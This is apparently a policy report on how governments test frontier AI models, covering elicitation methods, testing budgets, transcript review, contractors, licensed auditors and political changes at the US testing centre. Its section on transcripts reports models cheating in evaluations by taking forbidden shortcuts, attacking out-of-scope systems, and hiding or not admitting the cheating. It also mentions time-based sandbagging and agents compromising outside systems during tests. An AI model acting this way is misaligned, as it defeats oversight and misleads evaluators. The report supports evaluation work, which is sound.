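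Human studies can still help with later models. The institute uses them to work out what level of ability is worrying, then uses cheaper automated tests to check whether later models reach it. This works as long as people use the new model in much the same way as the old one.

Behaviour over long periods is difficult to test because extra staff cannot make up for a short testing window. Someone may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, for example. A model could also behave well until it sees evidence that testing is over, which AISI calls time-based sandbagging. Testers can give an agent a false date or an invented work history, but the agent may notice. There is little sign so far that models sandbag like this unprompted. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for its December 2025 trends report and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming.

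Some tests exist only in a simple form. In 2025 the institute's tests of criminal misuse used single written requests and checked only whether the model complied. They did not cover voice cloning or long conversations in which a fraudster coaxes the model into helping. The institute has since published a method for testing three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but this method still covers only text.

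Delaying tests is easier to defend for some of these harms than for others. A government has time to notice and respond after release if a chatbot slowly makes its users dependent, but finding out months later that a model greatly improves a novice's chance of making a pathogen could be disastrous.

### Five levels of elicitation

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with five to 20 times more computing would have. The methods below are listed roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most.

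Testing with standard prompts takes the fewest resources. The tester gives the model a clear task, perhaps with advice to plan its work in steps, and a small team can cover hundreds of tasks this way. The results show what the model does in response to a plain request.

Better tools and agent set-ups show what a model can do when it can act and see the results. A tester might add a command line, a program for analysing compiled code, or several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. A model that can't solve a cipher by reasoning alone may solve it easily once it can write and run a program. The Institute for Progress notes that finding the most effective set-up takes experiments, so this step requires engineers. UK AISI acknowledges that it doesn't always build a set-up specially for each model.

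Repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a model shows only some of the time. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail a single attempt 80% of the time. For its trends report, the institute normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. Repeated attempts don't help if the token budget stops every run before the model can finish the task.

Expert red-teaming shows the most a skilled person could do with the model, an upper limit that AISI says automated tests often miss. The institute forms teams of cyber and AI specialists who measure the least human help an agent needs to finish a task. An agent might complete eight steps of an attack and get stuck on the ninth, which an automated test would record as a failure. If one hint from an expert lets it finish, the model could save a competent attacker most of the work.

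Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer has suppressed or tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A tester who only prompted such a model could wrongly conclude that the protection was permanent. AISI also found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival much larger ones. It often lacks the access it needs to fine-tune closed models.

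The right amount of elicitation depends on who might misuse the model, so more expensive methods aren't always better. If the concern is misuse by beginners, the prompts should resemble theirs, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. An elaborate agent set-up would overstate what a beginner could achieve, but it would suit a test of what a well-funded criminal group could do.

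### Dividing 40 expert-days

In this example, a team of five experts has eight working days, or 40 expert-days, to cover cyber, biology, loss of control and persuasion. The expert-days needed for each step and the detection rates are invented. The expert-days include reading transcripts. The last column gives the chance of finding a dangerous ability, if the model has one, after completing that step and all the steps that take fewer expert-days.

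| Step | Extra expert-days per area | Total so far | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| Better tools and agent set-ups | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts | 5 | 10 | 65% |
| Expert red-teaming | 8 | 18 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 28 | 90% |

An even split gives each area ten days, enough for the first three steps. The team could instead take cyber through all five steps and divide the remaining 12 days among the other areas.

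| Area | Even plan | Chance | Concentrated plan | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 days | 65% | 28 days | 90% |
| Biology | 10 days | 65% | 5 days | 50% |
| Loss of control | 10 days | 65% | 5 days | 50% |
| Persuasion | 10 days | 65% | 2 days | 30% |
| Average | | 65% | | 55% |

The even plan would miss a cyberattack that the model can finish only with an expert's hint, and a biological ability that returns after fine-tuning. The concentrated plan would probably find the cyberattack, but it tries each biology task only once, so a model that produces a correct protocol one time in five would usually look incapable. For persuasion, staff would do little more than read the model's arguments. Neither plan includes a trial with people.

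If the four areas are equally important, the even plan is better, because testers find more per day in the early steps than in the later ones. Concentrating on cyber is better if cyber accounts for more than about 46% of the possible harm, assuming the other three areas share the rest equally. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks could therefore reasonably neglect persuasion, as long as it tells ministers it has done so.

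The team doesn't have to choose its main area in advance. It can spend eight days of effort on standard prompts in all four areas, then 26 days taking the most worrying area through the other four steps and six days adding tools in two others. That uses the same 40 days as the concentrated plan, but the team picks its main area after seeing some results. UK AISI's tiers of testing work similarly. However, specialists can't easily switch subjects, so if the early results point to biology and four of the five experts work on cyber, the team may be unable to follow up those results.

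### Transcripts and cheating

Transcript review can take up much of a budget like this. The Institute for Progress writes that evaluators must comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. The American institute's report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024), has a separate section on transcript review in its cyber methodology.

The need for review became clearer in July 2026, when UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to a goal. The tests were capture-the-flag tasks with rules limiting what the models could attack, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating. Staff checked this monitor against cases they had found by hand.

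Britain's safety institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in some of its runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

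The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and the institute thinks training methods matter more than capability. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

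An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody catches it. A program that checks only whether the model found the hidden text would count an answer obtained by cheating as a success. The institute reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated them. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

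Testers have to examine a model's actions to detect cheating, because asking the model is not reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

If one transcript takes 15 minutes to read, reading GPT-5.4's 475 runs would take about 119 hours, or 16 working days, which is 40% of the 40 expert-days in the example above. If an automated monitor flagged 100 runs, staff could read those and a random 50 of the others in five days. If none of the 50 contained cheating, staff could be 95% confident that it occurred in no more than about 6% of the unflagged runs, which could still be as many as 22 runs.

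Staff with less time could read only the successful runs, since a failed attempt to cheat can't raise the score. But they would then miss failures caused by broken tools, which make the model look weaker than it is. Software can speed up the reading. UK AISI has released two free programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help staff find the important parts of a long transcript and check their interpretation against it.

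### Fixed suites and tailored tests

UK AISI runs a fixed suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Giving every model the same tasks, tools and limits lets testers tell ministers whether the newest model is better than the last. Fixed tests also take few resources to repeat, and they leave testers less room to adjust the method after seeing a result they dislike.

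A fixed set-up can still favour some models, because prompts and tools that suit one may hold another back. METR (2024) notes that testers who work interactively with a model can tailor the test to its strengths and weaknesses. According to METR's protocol, general tests written in advance are harder to make, partly because testers must also specify beforehand how to interpret them. METR also expects people who spend time with a new generation of models to discover risks nobody had planned for.

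Tailoring makes comparisons between models less reliable if the newest model gets most of the attention. For example, an older model might score 40 with the standard set-up and 50 with a tailored one, while a newer model scores 45 and 70. The gap is five points with the standard set-up and 20 with the tailored one. If the team tailored the set-up only for the newer model, it would compare 70 with 40 and report a gap of 30 points, 10 of which would come from the team's uneven effort.

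Testers can avoid this by running the fixed suite on every model and reporting the tailored results separately. Spending the same number of days tailoring tests to each model would also make those results easier to compare, although testers would start further ahead on a model that resembles an earlier one. UK AISI's preregistration is a partial compromise because it fixes the tasks and scoring but not the final prompts.

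Even a fixed suite needs replacing when it becomes too easy for models. Testers can run the same models on both versions to connect old scores with new ones. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one when its agents took unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026. Such a comparison shows whether the new range is harder and whether it ranks the models differently, but running the extra tests and reviewing their transcripts leaves less time to test the next model.

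## Contractors, third-party evaluators and shared testing

Government testers can get more done by using people they don't employ. Outside testing can be arranged in four ways, which are easy to confuse, partly because the same firms take part in several of them. A government can buy tests or tools from a contractor. It can also borrow experts from other agencies and foreign institutes. A developer can hire an outside evaluator itself. Finally, a government could license private auditors and require developers to use them, as a draft American law proposes.

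| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who normally pays | Who gets the findings first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State buys from a contractor | State | State | State | UK AISI and Pattern Labs |
| State borrows experts | The public bodies involved | Each body pays its own staff | The public bodies involved | TRAINS taskforce, UK–US joint tests |
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Irregular's tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
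| State licenses auditors | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | State | Great American AI Act (draft) |

### What governments have bought

Pattern Labs, which now operates from Tel Aviv as Irregular, was one of UK AISI's earliest contractors. The institute's parent department, DSIT, hired the company in February 2024 for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) gives the price as £195,434. DSIT received one bid and said the services could "only be supplied by Pattern Labs Tech, Inc. owing to technical reasons".

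By April, DSIT (2024) had moved the end date, making the contract 12 weeks long, and raised the price by half to £293,151. That is about £24,400 a week, enough to pay nearly nine people at the top of the institute's current pay scale. If the company supplied fewer than nine people, employees might have been cheaper, but the institute had only just started recruiting.

A second contract with Pattern Labs, worth almost £460,000, began in September 2024 and ran for an initial six months, according to PublicTechnology. The company had to write new attacks on AI models, defences against those attacks, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

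The next table lists these two contracts with five others. DSIT (2024) also awarded the red-teaming contract directly and raised its price by half within weeks. That autumn, DSIT (2024) hired Faculty, a British AI company, to study the defences of closed AI systems. DSIT (2026) paid the research institute RAND Europe to develop ways to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure.

| Supplier | Work for UK AISI | Start | Value |
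|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards and advice | February 2024 | £293,151 |
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | February 2024 | £160,750 |
| Pattern Labs | New attacks on models, and defences | September 2024 | Almost £460,000 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | October 2024 | £2.3M |
| Faculty | Mapping weak points and safeguards | November 2024 | £298,630 |
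| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | July 2025 | £5M |
| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring infrastructure risks | January 2026 | £348,959 |

The list is incomplete, but two contracts make up more than four-fifths of its £8.9 million total. DSIT paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, because the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number in its suite (DSIT, 2025). That sum may include money for the evaluations themselves. DSIT received 18 bids for the £5 million contract, which went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, DSIT, 2025). So by 2025 the institute had far more suppliers to choose from, at least for some kinds of work.

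CAISI also contracted SecureBio to run biological evaluations, and SecureBio later won similar work from the European Commission, according to SecureBio (2026). In the Institute for Progress's model, a centre with a $10 million budget has about $0.8 million a year for contracts, which is less than the roughly $1 million cost of UK AISI's two contracts with Pattern Labs.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has contracted out a larger part of the job. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. According to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors in each of these lots hold workshops with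 the office to model the risk and set thresholds for concern, then build evaluation tools that stay "private to the Commission". The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. It will also assess frontier models, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

### Borrowing experts and sharing tests

Borrowing specialists through the TRAINS taskforce costs CAISI little, and those with security clearance can use intelligence that a contractor would never see. However, the specialists' own agencies decide how much time they can spare. According to Edwards, CAISI also works on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which handles much of federal purchasing. Like CAISI's partnership with OpenMined, this work may improve its methods but does not necessarily give the centre more people to run tests.

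UK AISI and its American counterpart signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024. They have since tested OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 together.

Institutes that test together can cover more subjects or check each other's results, but the same staff cannot fully do both. If two institutes each have enough specialists for two subjects, together they can test four subjects once or two subjects twice. Testing four is better when each institute trusts the other's work, but a surprising result, or one a government will act on, is a reason to test two subjects twice instead.

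Irregular provided a second set of results for UK AISI's experiment on token budgets. Each used its own private tasks, so neither had to show the other its tests. Their results agreed, which makes it less likely that a flaw in one set of tasks produced the finding. AISI does not mention a fee, so this was probably a research partnership rather than a purchase.

### Evaluators hired by developers

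Irregular does much of its work for developers. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that its website also lists Google as a customer, alongside the work it is known to have done for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The company has about 45 employees and runs tests that last days or weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

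Hurel and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which identifies three functions of outside evaluators: confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, checking its claims with independent methods, and adding to its staff. Adding staff may produce better tests, but it isn't an independent check. A reader of a system card therefore needs to know what the outside evaluator did and whether it chose its own methods.

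The developer normally sets the scope of these tests and supplies the model. As the Associated Press points out, it can also limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. A government contractor works for a customer whose interests differ from the developer's, but it still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models.

### Auditors licensed by the state

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would give the government some control over evaluators that developers hire. It would apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, they would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the director of CAISI.

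An auditor applying for a licence would have to disclose its funding, demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing each kind of catastrophic risk. Developers would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. They could impose narrow security rules, but the auditor would have to report any important limits on its access. Developers that broke the audit or access rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

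The draft includes some protection against lenient auditors. CAISI could order extra audits to check earlier findings, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate protections. But auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small firms might not take on this work without some immunity, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. The immunity also means that a merely careless auditor would risk little unless CAISI noticed the carelessness.

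Reviewing the reports would be manageable. Six developers would produce 12 regular reports a year. If two specialists spent ten working days on each, the reviews would take 240 person-days, slightly more than one full-time job. CAISI would also need staff to write the rules, vet applicants and repeat some of the tests.

These audits would not replace testing before release. Anthropic's launches have averaged one every 51 days, so a six-month audit would cover three or four of them, most already on sale. If an auditor decided that changes to a model had invalidated earlier findings, it would have to send CAISI a new report within seven days, but this would help only if the auditor saw the changes early enough. The audit provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, leaving time for at most five regular audits of each developer.

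### What a government has to keep

A government can outsource most of the work of building a test. *AISI ChemBio*, a notice from the energy department (DESNZ), which shares a purchasing team with DSIT, asks suppliers to write tasks and marking schemes, provide human results for comparison, and grade answers. Outside experts can also do red-teaming, and firms can supply computer systems and security. The more a tester relies on such support, the more a gap between contracts can disrupt its work. In June 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support at UK AISI, citing a need for "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026).

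The government should decide what a test is meant to find out. For its chemistry and biology work, UK AISI gives suppliers detailed guidance on each deliverable. The EU's contractors have more influence because they help set the thresholds at which a result becomes worrying. A threshold that is too high could make a dangerous model look acceptable, even if the test is good. The AI Office takes part in workshops and presumably can reject a proposed threshold, but its staff must be able to recognise a bad one.

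Some tests depend on secrets. Suppose intelligence shows that a terrorist group has the materials for a weapon but can't complete one laboratory step. A government tester could check whether a model helps with that step. Asking an outside contractor to write the test might reveal what the government knows, so the work should stay with people who have clearance.

Governments also have to interpret the results. A contractor can report that a model completed 30 of 100 cyber tasks, but whether hospitals need a warning depends on how well they defend their networks and who is likely to attack them. The EU AI Office has kept the decisions that follow from a test. It designs the evaluation framework, deals directly with developers, and can demand information, order corrections and impose fines (EU AI Office, 2026).

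### Telling good contractors from bad ones

The usual objection to heavy outsourcing is that a government without its own experts can't tell a good contractor from a bad one. DSIT's scoring for the £5 million contract, for example, gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Suppose two bidders have equal social value and the following true scores.

| Bidder | Quality | Price | Points if experts judge quality | Points if assessors give both 70 for quality |
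|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 68 | 61 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 67 |

Experts would choose A, but assessors who can't see the difference in quality would choose B because it is cheaper, even though price counts for only a fifth of the marks. After the award, an administrator can check that 200 cyber tasks arrived on time, but may not notice that solutions to half of them are on the internet.

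Supporters of outsourcing can reply that governments regularly buy complicated things they could not make themselves. Governments can ask outsiders to judge bids, test a contractor on a model whose abilities they already know, or have two contractors test the same model. If each contractor has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. DSIT has paid for an outside review of UK AISI's own risk assessment methods, according to its *Justification* (2025).

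A government needs fewer experts to check work than to do it, but it still needs someone to choose the reviewers, prepare the known answers and decide who is right when two contractors disagree. Two or three good specialists in each subject might be enough.

By that standard, the EU AI Office may be better prepared to supervise some of its contractors than others. Its AI safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That expertise should help the office judge the cybersecurity work, but it is less clear how many of the unit's staff could judge FAR.AI's work on biological threats.

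### Firms that serve both developers and governments

A contractor's conflicting interests can affect which tests it suggests, even if it never hides a result. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment*. UK AISI's larger contract with Irregular was worth less than 1% of that. Irregular's revenue isn't public, but developers are probably its more valuable customers, so it might hesitate to suggest a government test that would embarrass one of them. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

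A developer could also learn too much about the government's tests. SecureBio has written biological evaluations for CAISI and is writing them for the EU, and it also tested GPT-5.5 before release. If a firm uses similar questions for governments and developers, a developer could train a model on the questions it has seen and raise the model's scores on the government's tests. The Commission's rule that its tools must stay private prevents direct copying, but it can't stop a specialist from reusing an idea.

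Testers that use the same suppliers can also make the same mistakes. The 9% chance that two contractors both miss a dangerous ability applies only if they work independently. If both rely on the same virologist, and that virologist doesn't know about a particular method, the chance could be close to 30%. A government, a foreign institute and a developer might then report the same reassuring result from tests that all have the same flaw.

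Banning evaluators from working for developers would remove some of these conflicts, but it would also exclude many of the most experienced people. The American draft leaves this problem to CAISI's regulations. If CAISI defined independence strictly, firms such as Irregular might not qualify, while a loose definition would change very little. The European Commission has also been consulting experts on rules for the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators.

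Requiring firms to disclose their clients and how much of their income comes from each would be more practical. A state tester could also insist that different employees handle government and developer work on the same model. That separation may be hard in some specialties at Irregular, which has only about 45 people.

### Supervision after the Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had compromised outside organisations' systems during cyber tests run with Irregular. Irregular attributed all three disclosures to the same fault in a test environment (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Its chief executive later said the company had corrected the fault the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

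The incidents happened even though these customers had plenty of technical expertise. Expert staff can therefore fail to supervise a contractor if nobody checks the test environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

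Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If each case was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one. Inspecting the environment before testing, or monitoring every run automatically, is much more likely to reveal such a problem.

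Customers also depend on contractors to tell them about faults. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. The "key findings" it later published still did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record. SC Media's commentary recommends contracts that let a customer find out, months later if necessary, whether its tests used a faulty set-up. This requires the evaluator to record the configuration of every run.

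Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, and SC Media reports further work on documentation and on rechecking its environments. It is not public whether UK AISI was still a customer or whether the fault affected any government test. Under the institute's second contract in 2024, the company's team met an AISI researcher once a week. Such meetings are useful for reviewing attacks and reports but would be unlikely to reveal a configuration error unless someone also inspected the system.

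Work done in-house would still need such checks. Agents also took unauthorised actions that summer in tests run by UK AISI's own staff. A second team, inside or outside the institute, could inspect the environment before a high-risk test for much less than the cost of running the test twice.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and leading developers signed a voluntary safety pact with the White House that provides for outside auditors. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model for months, which would avoid many of the problems of a one-week testing window. They could also examine models that only employees use.

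Embedded evaluators could relieve state testers of routine work. Suppose a state tester spends 60 of every 100 expert-days on standard tests. If embedded evaluators ran those tests, and the state tester spent 12 days repeating a fifth of them and five days reading the reports, it would save 43 days. It could use that time for classified work, or for comparing rival developers' unreleased models, which an evaluator inside one company can't easily do.

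The saving depends on the state tester receiving the full results and trusting them. The Associated Press reported in November that the Trump administration had not said how it would monitor companies' compliance with the pact. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing has if developers also set up or hire their own evaluators. A developer might offer the government less access, arguing that an outside firm has already checked its model. If evaluators get more work from developers, they may also hire specialists away from state testers.

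Private testing shows no sign so far of displacing government testing in Britain, where ministers promised UK AISI another £120 million a few weeks after the developers made their promises. The risk is greater for CAISI, which has few people to check an evaluator's work and no announced right to see the reports. Under the draft licensing law, CAISI would receive audit reports, but a government tester could seek reports without waiting for legislation. It could offer to stop repeating most routine tests if the developer shared its evaluators' full reports and kept giving the government direct access for the remaining tests.

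## Political changes and the loss of testing capacity

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the American testing centre, CAISI, twice, removed one director after four days and told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI seems to have kept testing throughout, but it has lost senior people and now publishes so little that outsiders can't tell how much testing it still does.

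### Durable capacity

A tester's capacity is durable if its staff, agreements with developers, test suites and ability to publish survive a change of government or minister. A tester can keep some of these and lose others. Publication can stop or resume within a day. Test suites remain when their authors leave, but they go out of date if nobody maintains them. Voluntary agreements last only as long as both the government and the developer want them.

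Staff take the longest to replace. Suppose a centre loses ten of its 30 technical staff in one month. If it then recruits one person a month, and each needs four months to become useful, the centre will return to full strength after 14 months. A minister who regretted the cut could not reverse it as quickly as a ban on publishing, which could be lifted by email.

Political changes can affect a testing team's mission, its capacity, or both. If a minister tells a team to stop studying chatbots' effects on users and test Chinese models instead, its mission changes, but it may test as many models as before. Cutting the team from 30 people to 20 reduces its capacity even if its mission stays the same. Over several years, a change of mission can also destroy capacity in the neglected subject, because its specialists leave and nobody updates their tests.

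### The American centre since January 2025

The next table separates what public evidence shows about each event's effect on CAISI from effects that are plausible but unproven.

| Date | Event | Known effect on capacity | Plausible but unproven effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order | None; the institute stays open | Uncertainty leads some staff to leave |
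| Early 2025 | The first director leaves, and NIST dismisses some recent hires | Loss of a leader | Loss of some testers |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute CAISI | None | Staff time shifts towards foreign models |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | More tasks, with no money attached | Less time for each task |
| April 2026 | The White House removes Collin Burns | Loss of an experienced researcher | Fewer applicants from Anthropic |
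| June 2026 | Officials halt published assessments | Less public evidence; testing continues | Harder recruitment, and more undetected mistakes |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns | The head of NIST also has to run CAISI | Slower decisions |
| August 2026 | Paul Christiano leaves as head of AI safety | Loss of a senior specialist | Weaker test design |
| September 2026 | Second renaming | None | None obvious |
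| October 2026 | Reported plan to move three officials to the White House | Unclear | Less supervision of tests, or more influence |

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but the Commerce Department could keep running the US AI Safety Institute without it. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, stepped down after a year, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. Under her, the institute had reached its first agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Updated versions of both agreements were still in force in 2026.

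The effect of the staff cuts is much less clear. The institute was young and had many recent hires, so it was vulnerable when NIST dismissed probationary employees, but it is not known how many testers it lost.

The June 2025 renaming changed the centre's stated purpose more than its testing. The full title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and slides by NIST (2025) present it as industry's main contact in government. But testing for security risks predates the renaming. When the Commerce Department appointed Christiano under President Biden, it said his tests would focus on "capabilities of national security concern".

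Despite any staff losses, CAISI still had enough people to examine leading models after the change. On 30 September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) later cited as an example of CAISI's value. That November it tested Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do, and the centre's mission grew much faster than its capacity. The Institute for Progress estimated that doing everything in the plan would cost several times CAISI's budget. The administration later asked Congress to increase the centre's funding for fiscal 2027, which suggests that it did not want CAISI to decline.

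The second renaming seems to have changed only the name. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited on 30 September 2026, still lists testing and evaluation among its main activities.

### The halt to published assessments

In early June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out President Trump's 2 June executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed sources, who also said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

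The halt was part of a struggle over who controls testing. The June order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted testing to give more weight to security, and some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Hindustan Times also reports that a national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

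White House officials had already told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order. Taking down the page made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised, but it didn't cancel the agreements, and there is no public sign that any of the companies withdrew.

The halt has lasted longer than its original explanation would suggest. The administration finished its testing framework by 1 August, but the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Agencies may still be building the classified tests, which would mean the order is not fully in effect, but that would not explain why CAISI couldn't publish results about biology or about models that have been on sale for months.

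The halt also had exceptions. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Wall Street Journal's report, and in July UK AISI announced a joint assessment with its American counterpart of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the administration may be more willing to publish comparisons that favour American companies, but two cases are too few to show a policy.

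Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

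Senator Ted Budd's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), sounds firmer than the letter. Under the letter's wording, the administration could keep classified findings secret and publish the rest. That is a modest request, and it is hard to see what security interest only a full halt would serve. According to the Associated Press, Congress also began asking about the halt in August.

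The administration has kept other information about testing secret. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined in a letter to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

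All of this makes CAISI's mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers can't examine its methods or compare its results with their own. It doesn't directly reduce the number of models the centre can test. The June order could also slow the repair of weaknesses that developers don't know about. Budd notes that it lets the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

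### Departures from the top

Chris Fall took over CAISI in April 2026, after the White House removed Burns, and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but the department gave no details when CyberScoop asked why he left.

Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI three weeks after he was sworn in as director of NIST. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent director in November. An acting director can approve tests and sign agreements, but Raman also runs the rest of NIST and may prefer to leave long-term choices, such as which new test suite to build, to the permanent director.

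Christiano's departure is probably a more direct loss of expertise. He left in August 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded in 2021, but stayed on as a senior technical adviser at NIST. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, and the announcement said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and model evaluations. CAISI can therefore still ask his advice on some subjects, but not on testing OpenAI's models.

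CAISI may have kept testing despite departures like these. Two sources told Transformer in July that it was testing frontier models as it always had. The evidence for the autumn is weaker. The Financial Times reported in September that American testers had received Claude Mythos 5.1, which suggests that CAISI still had access to new models, but how thoroughly it tested them is unknown.

### The White House reporting line

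On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. The same report says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House became involved around April, the month Burns lost his job.

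The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, citing two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts could describe the same arrangement, with the informal reporting starting before any formal transfer. It is unclear whether the three officials have changed offices, or who now approves CAISI's tests.

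President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and none is from CAISI. OPM could help CAISI by approving higher pay and faster hiring for its technical staff, but there is no sign yet that it has done so.

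### Independence, secrecy and influence

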